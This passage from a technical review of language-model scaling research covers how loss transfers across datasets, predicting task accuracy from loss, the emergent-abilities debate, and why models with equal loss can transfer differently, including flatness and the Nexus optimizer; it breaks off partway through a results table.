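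The largest models they trained were a Llama with 417 million parameters and a Mamba with 420 million. Llama is a transformer, which can directly use every earlier token in its input, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of fixed size. They trained both on FineWeb-Edu, on C4 (a filtered web crawl) and on a version of The Pile, a mixture of many sources, without its copyrighted parts. They added public models with up to 20 billion parameters, including the GPT-NeoX and Pythia families. Not every combination of data, tokenizer and architecture existed, so they compared models that differed in one of these and matched in the other two.

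The shifted power law fitted well throughout, apart from some checkpoints with high loss early in training. To compare the effects, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the area between the original curve and the new one, in bits per byte, over an interval from 0 to 2:

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
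| Context length (how much text the model sees at once) | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

The average gap over the interval is 0.11 bits per byte when the training data changes and at most 0.01 when anything else does. Just removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

They also compared individual Llama and Mamba models after about 8 billion training tokens. The second column below is the average loss on five text datasets, and the last is the average over five tasks, including the three shown. MMLU is the multi-subject exam test.

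| Model and training data | Text loss | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| Llama, The Pile | 3.41 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| Mamba, The Pile | 3.41 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

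The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average text loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74 nats. The Llama trained on The Pile has a lower text loss but a higher task loss than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On these averages, switching from Llama to Mamba makes much less difference than changing the training data.

The results are less consistent on individual tasks. Most of the 0.74 gap comes from MMLU. Without MMLU, the gap shrinks to about 0.16, no larger than the gap between Llama and Mamba on FineWeb-Edu, also without MMLU. MMLU loss is also erratic: a slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 3.52 on it, against 2.24 for the larger one. On ARC-Easy, the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 nats despite having the same loss, 2.90, on FineWeb-Edu. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the paired models as closely matched, which is accurate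 for HellaSwag but overstates the match on ARC-Easy. The curves are better evidence than these pairs because each is fitted to hundreds of checkpoints.

One group of public models deviated from the expected curve even though its training data matched. Unlike the other models, these use the same weights to read tokens in and to score the possible next tokens, which is called weight tying. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as the cause but did not test it. They also tried only two learning rates, two schedules and two values of weight decay, and dropped the Adam optimizer because most of its runs failed to converge. Other experiments have found that some optimizers change transfer at equal loss.

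*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing many more settings on a single dataset, FineWeb-Edu. Lourie and colleagues trained thousands of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing the training settings, and sometimes the architecture, at random. They then compared loss with performance on six multiple-choice tasks. Models with the same loss performed similarly on a given task, whatever their size or architecture, but the relationship differed greatly between tasks, and lower loss did not always go with better performance. Lourie and colleagues conclude that loss "fully captures capability" when the data stay fixed, though six multiple-choice tests of small models are limited evidence for such a broad claim. They agree that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

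### What equal loss supports

When two models trained on the same data have the same held-out loss, these experiments give reason to expect similar losses on other text and, more loosely, similar performance on tasks. Equal loss is not grounds for expecting this if the training data differ, even when both losses are measured on the same test text. Comparing each model's loss on its own training source is even less informative because, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out, every dataset has its own rate of improvement and its own loss floor. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' fits, the floor was 0.85 nats for StarCoder and 2.17 for FineWeb, so a model trained on code can have a far lower loss than one trained on web pages without being better at anything the two have in common.

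A larger model trained on the same data should do better on other sources by about as much as its held-out loss predicts, because size moves the model along the loss-to-loss curve. Developers mostly have to change the training data to get a lower loss on other sources at the same held-out loss, which is the counterpart of effective robustness. When a new model has both more parameters and different training data, a fall in loss doesn't show how much each contributed to its better transfer.

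The evidence is limited in range because the models Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had at most 420 million parameters, and some of the larger public models had too few checkpoints to fit a curve. The formula also assumes that loss on the new data falls whenever loss on the old data falls, which did not hold for the single-cell models whose benchmark loss rose during training.

Task loss can fall without the model answering more questions correctly, because the loss uses only the probability of the correct answer, whereas a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Mamba's task loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the power law as well as any other, but the model never scored above chance.

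## From loss to task accuracy: 104 models and a second look at them

People who want a model to answer questions care about how many it gets right. If accuracy follows held-out loss closely enough, developers can forecast it from small models, and a falling loss curve is good evidence of growing ability. The best support for a close link between loss and accuracy comes from experiments that kept the training data fixed.

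### Predicting the average error

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 transformers with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets drawn mostly from the web: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. For a given compute budget, about 20 training tokens per parameter gives roughly the lowest loss. Many developers go far beyond that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The models were therefore trained on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

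The prediction takes two steps. A version of the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss on C4 text from the compute and the number of tokens per parameter. A second formula turns that loss, L, into the share of questions answered wrongly, averaged over a set of tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that very poor models approach, and k and γ are fitted constants. Each time the loss falls by a fixed amount, the gap between ε and the model's error rate grows by a fixed factor. Suppose ε is 80%, γ is 2, and a model has an error rate of 70%. A fall of 0.35 nats doubles the gap from 10 points to 20, which brings the error rate to 60%. Another fall of 0.35 nats doubles the gap to 40 points, which brings the error rate to 40%. So if the formula holds, equal reductions in loss bring larger and larger gains in accuracy.

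For each dataset, Gadre and colleagues fitted the second formula to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the six together. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions.

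| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The predictions are very accurate for the averages but not for single tasks. On HellaSwag, the prediction was off by 80%, so the predicted error rate was either 1.8 times the true rate or a fifth of it.

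The 0.05% error was probably partly luck. It rises to 10.64% when the 1.4-billion-parameter model is left out of the fit, and the same method missed by 3.6% for a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens. The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues averaged only the 17 of their 46 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points. They report that adding harder tasks such as MMLU does not invalidate the result. Still, the main test mostly leaves out abilities that only larger models have, where forecasts would be most useful.

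### Equal loss, equal scores

If loss alone determines task performance, a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should score alike whenever their losses match. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints of each model on twelve tasks, six in each language.

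On every task, the checkpoints of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against training loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against compute. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, as did published results for the LLaMA and Pythia families. The one exception was the largest LLaMA, which, in the first tenth of its training, scored below smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused this.

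The curves had two shapes. On eight tasks, including HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA, scores rose from the start. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Du and colleagues propose to define emergence by loss instead, so that an ability is emergent if only models with a lower loss have it. With a fixed amount of data, loss falls steadily as models get larger, so a threshold in loss produces a threshold in size. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer.

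These results support using loss to compare models, but they also show a limit to forecasting from it. The 28 smaller models all scored near chance on the four harder tests. Someone who had trained only those models would have seen loss fall smoothly without learning when, or whether, scores on those tests would start to rise. This is a mild example of what nost worries about, which is that some abilities appear only late in the fall of the loss.

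In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested whether the way a model reaches its loss makes a difference. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on parts of one corpus. Some models trained on each document once, and others up to 64 times. A third group trained on the documents together with paraphrases, which a small language model had written as questions, tables and similar formats.

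A repeated or paraphrased token usually lowered the loss less than a fresh one. But models with the same validation loss did about equally well on tasks, however they were trained. This held for mean accuracy on five tasks and for mean task loss on others, such as GSM8K, where small models rarely get the right answer.

Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts capability "independent of training setting". Their evidence is narrower, because the models are small, the curves show averages over tasks, and even the paraphrases come from the same documents. The result extends the rule that models with equal loss get equal scores to new ways of using one corpus. It doesn't conflict with the finding that a different corpus shifts the relationship between loss and scores.

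### The 46 tasks one at a time

Gadre and colleagues published their results for all 46 tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at each task separately. On only 18 of them, or 39%, did performance improve smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- **Inverse:** performance gets worse as the loss falls. (Some researchers build tests specifically to find such cases.)
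- **Nonmonotonic:** performance changes direction at least once.
- **Noisy:** there is a trend, but individual models lie far from it.
- **Trendless:** performance has no clear relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** performance stays flat and then rises steeply, in an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

The 39% figure depends on the models and the test format as well as the tasks. Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by shape and gave no numerical cut-off for a good fit. A task too hard for every model in the set will also look trendless, even if larger models would improve on it steadily.

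They checked ten of the tasks against DataDecide, a separate public collection of models with up to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction among the models trained by Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two projects used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the 104 models showed a trend, but DataDecide did not because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

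The relationship also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring loss first on C4 text and then on code in 100 programming languages. In CoQA, the questions about a passage form a conversation.

| Task | At equal loss on C4 text | At equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both groups score the same | C4 models score much higher |
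| CoQA | RedPajama models score higher | C4 models score higher |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. A likely reason for the difference is that RedPajama contains code, while C4 consists of filtered web pages, so a RedPajama model has a lower loss on code than a C4 model with the same HellaSwag score. When loss is measured on code, RedPajama models therefore seem to score poorly for their loss, but only because they are better at code. A claim that two models with equal loss should score alike has to specify the text on which loss is measured. A developer choosing a training corpus could otherwise reach opposite conclusions from the two plots.

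### Why an average is easier to predict

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average over 17 tasks well, even though accuracy on at least one of those tasks, CommonsenseQA, changed direction.

Part of the explanation is that errors partly cancel when averaged. If the predictions for 17 tasks are typically off by 8 points each, in unrelated directions, their average is typically off by only about 2 points (8 divided by the square root of 17). But errors the tasks share don't cancel. If the fitted curve is too steep for most tasks, it will be too steep for the average as well.

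An average can also be smoother than any of the tasks in it. In this invented example, each of four tasks jumps once from 25% to 65% accuracy, at a different loss:

| Loss | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.8 | 65% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| 2.6 | 65% | 65% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 25% | 55% |
| 2.2 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

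The average accuracy rises in a straight line, although accuracy on any single task does not. A line fitted to the first four rows would correctly predict the average in the fifth, but would not show that Task D was about to jump. It would fail at a loss of 2.0, where it predicts 75%, because every task has already jumped. A good forecast of the average is therefore useful for comparing training recipes, but a hospital or a bank can learn little from it about the one ability it needs.

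### All-or-nothing scoring

Some of the sudden jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ℓ tokens and the model has the same loss on each, the probability of getting all of them right is exp(−ℓ × loss per token). For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

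| Loss per token | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 61% |

On a test with a few hundred questions, the first two models would both score close to zero. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, although the model had been getting better at predicting each token all along. A score that gave partial credit would show steady progress. Gadre and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their formula, with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer.

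Du and colleagues replied with evidence from MMLU and C-Eval, where the answer is a single letter, so length can't be the cause. Accuracy on these tests is still all-or-nothing, because only the model's top choice counts. They therefore rescored the checkpoints with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. On both measures, the models began to do better than chance only when the loss fell below the same threshold.

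The Brier score did improve before that point, but because the models became less overconfident, not because they were learning the answers. Suppose a test has four options and each is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that gives every option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, even though neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

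Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They applied the same reasoning to four tasks on which the 2023 paper reported that emergence disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that those scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than chance.

The probability of the correct answer's text can mislead in a similar way. In earlier experiments that Du and colleagues cite, the wrong options also became more probable during training, and the probabilities of the right and wrong options diverged only towards the end.

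The reply is convincing for multiple-choice tests. It is weaker for GSM8K, where a solution takes several steps and Du and colleagues report only exact matches, so compounding errors could still explain the threshold. Their scores on the four harder tasks began to rise only once the loss fell below 2.2, and then rose gradually rather than in a jump.

### Tokens learned in steps

Sudden changes may also occur in the loss itself, on individual tokens, and disappear in the average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how many small jumps could add up to a smooth power law. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a procedure, which a network has either learned or not. The argument then runs as follows:

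1. Rank the pieces by how often they help to predict text, and suppose that the piece with rank k is needed with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1).
2. Training adds the most frequently needed pieces first. A model with n pieces still has a higher loss wherever the text calls for one of the others.
3. The probabilities of all the missing pieces add up to roughly a constant times n^−α. If each missing piece costs the same extra loss where it is needed, the loss above the floor is also proportional to n^−α.
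4. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α.

By a similar argument, if a network has to see a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α/(α+1).

To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed such a law. In each subtask, a network had to compute whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd. The loss on a single subtask dropped abruptly once the network or the dataset was large enough, while the average loss over all subtasks followed a power law.

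The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several pieces of knowledge. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any gradual curve.

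They also found that most tokens had a loss near zero. The average came mainly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. A change in average loss can therefore come mostly from tokens the model still predicts badly.

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs. In the main run, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each validation token at successive checkpoints. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's losses, with a high plateau, a drop and a lower plateau, and took the middle of the drop as the token's learning time.

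The drops had similar shapes once Wang and colleagues lined them up. The learning times varied widely and roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. The researchers could closely reproduce how fast the total loss fell using only the typical shape and the spread of learning times. The same method worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of the training time. The loss on the example tokens they plotted dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds.

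A good fit is limited evidence for steps, because an S-shaped curve with a wide drop can also describe a gradual decline. The method also fits one main drop per token, whereas Michaud and colleagues saw several improvements on most tokens. Wang and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which they gave more weight to passages with many tokens due to be learned in the next part of training. Validation loss fell 11% faster, so the learning times contain useful information about what a model is ready to learn.

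Neither group measured whether a step in the loss on particular tokens causes a jump in task accuracy. But a task may well depend on a few tokens that models learn late. The average loss would barely move when a model learned them, as with the critical tokens in the invented example of Models A and B.

### Measures closer to the task

Since the average over general text leaves out so much, several groups have tried to predict performance from measures closer to the task. The simplest is task loss, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues could predict even when the training data changed. It is especially useful for small models, because it keeps improving while their accuracy stays near chance. Some developers, including the Llama 3 team, predict task loss from compute and then accuracy from task loss. The second step is the harder one for multiple-choice questions, because task loss doesn't account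 for the wrong options.

When the model has to write its own solution, the counterpart of task loss is the probability it gives to a reference solution, a worked answer supplied with the problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used this to predict pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Their formula is

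−ln(pass-at-k) = ξ + K × (−ln G)^κ

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions, and ξ, K and κ are constants fitted separately for each k. They compared it with a formula based on compute and one based on parameters and training tokens. The data came from checkpoints of eight Pythia models, tested on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

All three formulas predicted the results of the model trained with the most compute about equally well. The one based on reference solutions was slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. It was also more stable on GSM8K. Its constants were already close to their final values when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted them only to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, while the other two formulas needed models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's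 compute. It did not have this advantage on MATH, where its exponent κ was stable over a factor of only about 100 in compute, compared with about 1,000 for the exponent in the compute formula.

Unstable constants matter most for long-range forecasts. With the fewest attempts per problem, the compute formula has a floor of about 2 on GSM8K, so no amount of compute would raise the success rate above 14%. The formula based on parameters and tokens, fitted to the same models and problems, has a floor of 3.87, which limits the success rate to about 2%.

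Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't know why one particular reference solution is so informative when a problem can have many valid ones. They also leave open whether the measure would stay reliable if developers optimised for it.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast accuracy with a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 public training runs to learn how accuracy on 66 tasks usually develops. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual validation tokens, and predicts the accuracies for the rest of the run.

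The main baseline converted average loss into accuracy using a logistic (S-shaped) curve, fitted separately for each task. Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate, but its average error was still 3.56 percentage points, against 1.99 for NeuNeu. The table shows the errors on four tasks, in percentage points, and includes a version of NeuNeu given only past accuracies.

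| Task | Always guessing the average accuracy | Logistic curve from loss | Past accuracies only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, predicting accuracy from the exact future loss was hardly better than always guessing the average accuracy in the training records. NeuNeu kept about 90% of its overall improvement over the logistic curve when it was given only past accuracies, and the token probabilities added the other 10%. A version given the average probability instead of the individual token probabilities did no better than the version given only past accuracies. This suggests that the individual probabilities contain information about later performance that averaging removes.

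Hu and colleagues also tested how well each method predicts which of two runs will end with the higher accuracy on a task. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curve 63.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because NeuNeu is given early accuracies from the run it is forecasting and the logistic curve is not. Developers who are still deciding whether to start a run don't have those accuracies.

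## Models with the same loss and different performance on new tasks

Du et al. and Qin et al. found that models trained on the same corpus score about equally well when their losses match. They observed this in models trained in ordinary ways, but equal loss does not guarantee equal scores. Many of a large network's possible weight settings give the same probabilities on text from the training source, but two such settings can behave differently on other text or after further training.

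### What the loss leaves open

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that low loss on held-out text can't explain some of the most useful abilities of language models. Because the loss is an average over text from one source, text that the source never produces has no effect on it, and rare text has very little. If one document in a million contains a certain kind of prompt, and a model gives the right continuation a thousandth of the probability it should, the average loss per document rises by only 0.000007 nats.

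In the simplest case study, the training text is in an artificial language whose sentences, such as aaabbb, follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, and the training loss does not depend on how a model continues it. A model could still follow the first rule by adding two b's.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it eight-letter prompts that no valid sentence could begin with. Its completions obeyed the first rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds, while an untrained network never obeyed it. They then trained two more models with an extra term in the training objective that taught one model bad completions of such prompts and the other good ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different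 rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the first model's 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero in real text, so the paper also considers prompts that are very improbable. It uses an artificial training distribution for which an ideal model can provably learn a new task from examples in its prompt. For any difference in loss, however small, the paper constructs a second model whose loss is within that difference of the ideal model's, but which gets the answer wrong once the list of examples is long enough.

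This proves only that such a model exists. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce it, and the first case study had to use an objective designed to produce its badly behaved model. Experiments are needed to find out how often models with the same loss differ in ability in practice.

### Equal loss on text with a known minimum

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text, which makes it hard to say whether two models have learned the same probabilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, avoided this problem by generating their own text. Their three sources were a random grammar that builds sentences as trees, a hidden Markov model (a simple generator that moves between unobserved states), and the public language model OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could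 calculate the minimum loss for each source, which was 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats respectively.

Liu and colleagues say that a model at this minimum is in the saturation regime. All such models have the same loss, so loss cannot explain any difference between them.

Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 730 million parameters to fill in a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, as BERT does, rather than to predict the next token. They mostly measured transfer with a linear probe. They froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations, for example to identify the grammatical category at a given position in the sentence's syntax tree. They found three ways to produce models with nearly equal loss but different transfer.

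The simplest method was to keep training after the loss had levelled off, which raised accuracy by a further 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the text from the hidden Markov model. Larger models also transferred better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Their accuracy was 6.9 points higher on the grammar text, 4.5 points higher on the hidden Markov model text and 2.0 points higher on the OPT text.

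For the third comparison, they changed the training algorithm and kept the architecture, a transformer with 235 million parameters. One version used AdamW, a standard optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes of the weights). The other had an extra objective meant to damage transfer without affecting the loss. They also tested a hypothetical "look-up table", a model whose internal representation consists only of the correct probabilities. They could calculate these probabilities, so they needed no network and trained the probe on them directly.

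| Model of the grammar text | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest possible loss and the lowest accuracy. This helps to answer the objection that larger models may transfer better only because their loss is slightly closer to the minimum. If the last few thousandths of a nat explained the difference in transfer, the look-up table should have done best.

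For the grammar and the hidden Markov model, the models differed in how easily a classifier could read useful information from their representations. The task text came from the same source as the training text, so this difference did not depend on a change in the data. The failure in the a-and-b language was different, because there the models gave different answers to unfamiliar prompts.

The main reason for caution is that large models of natural text are probably not close to saturation. The normally trained model in the table was 0.008 nats above its minimum loss, whereas the corrected Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla about 0.16 nats above its estimated minimum. Further from the minimum, differences in loss are bigger and may well predict more of the differences in performance.

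### Flatness

Liu and colleagues then looked for a property of the weights that would separate models with equal loss, and found one in flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measured it with second derivatives. The second derivative of the loss with respect to one weight describes how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights, and its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, one for each weight. Near a minimum, adding independent random changes with variance s² to all the weights raises the loss on average by about

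½ × s² × Tr(H)

so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

On a third task with the grammar text, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%. The model trained to transfer badly had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%, so the same small random changes would raise its loss 2.4 times as much. Size showed the same pattern. Among models with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as they got larger, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. (To compare models of different sizes, Liu and colleagues treated each small transformer as a large one with duplicated weights.)

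Liu and colleagues also offer a reason why ordinary training would find flat minima. Each training step uses a random batch of text, so the weights keep moving a little even after the average loss has stopped falling. They prove that this movement gradually carries the weights towards flatter minima. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights directly against each batch's gradient. It also assumes that the steps are very small and that the weights start at a minimum. The experiments used AdamW, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

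There is less evidence that flatter solutions transfer better. Liu and colleagues prove this for a one-layer transformer that learns to fill in a missing bracket in a balanced string. Some solutions predict the bracket from random features of the string, but the flattest one counts left and right brackets, which the new task also requires. The larger experiments show only a correlation across a small number of models.

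### Close and distant minima

A second candidate is how close a model's weights are to the best weights for each data source. A pretraining corpus mixes sources such as web pages, mathematics and code, and each source has its own loss and its own best weights. Training minimises the average loss across sources. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nexus* that two models can have the same average loss even if one is close to the best weights for every source and the other is far from all of them. They expect the first to do better on new tasks.

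They prove this for a simplified case. Suppose the loss on source k is

L_k(θ) = c + (a/2) × (distance from θ to the minimum for source k)²

where θ stands for the weights, a for the curvature, and c for the lowest loss that any source can reach in that region of weight space. With K sources, the average loss is lowest at the mean of the K minima. If the minimum for a new task comes at random from the same distribution as the others, the expected loss on that task is

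E[L_T] = C_train + (a/K)σ²

Here C_train is the training loss and σ² is the spread of the minima, their average squared distance from the centre of the distribution. An example with a = 1 and K = 4 shows where the difference comes from:

| | Distant minima | Close minima |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, σ² | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Lowest possible loss on each source, c | 1.850 | 1.985 |
| Added by the compromise, on the training sources | 0.150 | 0.015 |
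| **Training loss** | **2.00** | **2.00** |
| Added by the compromise, on a new task | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| **Expected loss on a new task** | **2.10** | **2.01** |

The weights lie at the mean of the training sources' minima, so on average they are closer to those minima than to the minimum for a new task. The more spread out the minima are, the more the training loss underestimates the loss on a new task.

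Dividing by K makes the effect small when there are many sources. Chen and colleagues say pretraining typically uses more than 50. With 50 sources, the gap between the two models in the example would shrink from 0.09 nats to 0.007.

The theorem also assumes that every task has the same curvature in all directions and the same lowest loss, and that new tasks resemble the training sources. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a set of school maths problems is not much like a random draw from the sources of a web-scale corpus. A second theorem allows less regular loss functions, but it gives only an upper limit on the gap, which doesn't prove that the model with closer minima will do better.

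### How the Nexus optimizer works

Measuring the distances directly would require finding the best weights for every source at every step, which would take far too much computation. Chen and colleagues use gradients instead. The gradient on a batch of text is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. When the gradients for two sources point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. Chen and colleagues prove that, given some conditions on the curvature, this similarity limits how far the minima can be from the trained weights.

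Nexus increases the similarity with a change to the order of the calculations:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Compute the gradient on one small batch, scale it to a fixed length, and immediately move the copy a small step against it.
3. Do the same with the next batch, starting from the copy's new position, and continue for a set number of batches.
4. Work out how far the copy has moved from the original, and pass this displacement, with its sign reversed, to AdamW in place of the usual gradient. AdamW then updates the original model.
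5. Reset the copy to the updated weights and start again.

Ordinary training computes the gradients of all these batches at the same weights, whereas Nexus computes the second batch's gradient at weights already updated on the first batch. On average over the possible orders of the batches, and up to an error term, this adds a push towards weights where the gradients align. A larger step in the copy makes the push stronger. The procedure doesn't require source labels, since consecutive batches from a varied corpus usually come from different sources. It added 2.5% to the training time of a model with 3 billion parameters.

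### Results at 3 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues at ByteDance trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 110 billion tokens from an in-house dataset, from which they had removed benchmark questions. The AdamW and Nexus runs otherwise used the same settings. The out-of-distribution (OOD) loss below is measured on a separate in-house corpus. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

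| | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (held-out) | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| OOD loss | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH500 | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| MMLU | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| MBPP | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| GPQA | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The abstract describes the GSM8K result as an improvement of up to 15.0%. This means percentage points, and the relative gain is 34%.

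Nexus's OOD loss was 0.012 nats lower than AdamW's, three times the difference in pretraining loss (0.004). When Chen and colleagues trained the AdamW model for twice as long, its pretraining loss fell by 0.015 and its OOD loss by 0.009. At that rate, Nexus's lower pretraining loss would account for about 0.002 of the 0.012. Nexus also had a slightly lower OOD loss than the AdamW model with twice the training (1.290 against 1.293).

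The gain in average accuracy is fairly consistent. Over two runs of each optimizer, the averages were 37.4% and 40.3%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 points. The gain on GSM8K depends much more on the setting:

| 3-billion-parameter models | GSM8K, AdamW | GSM8K, Nexus | Average, AdamW | Average, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 44% | 59% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
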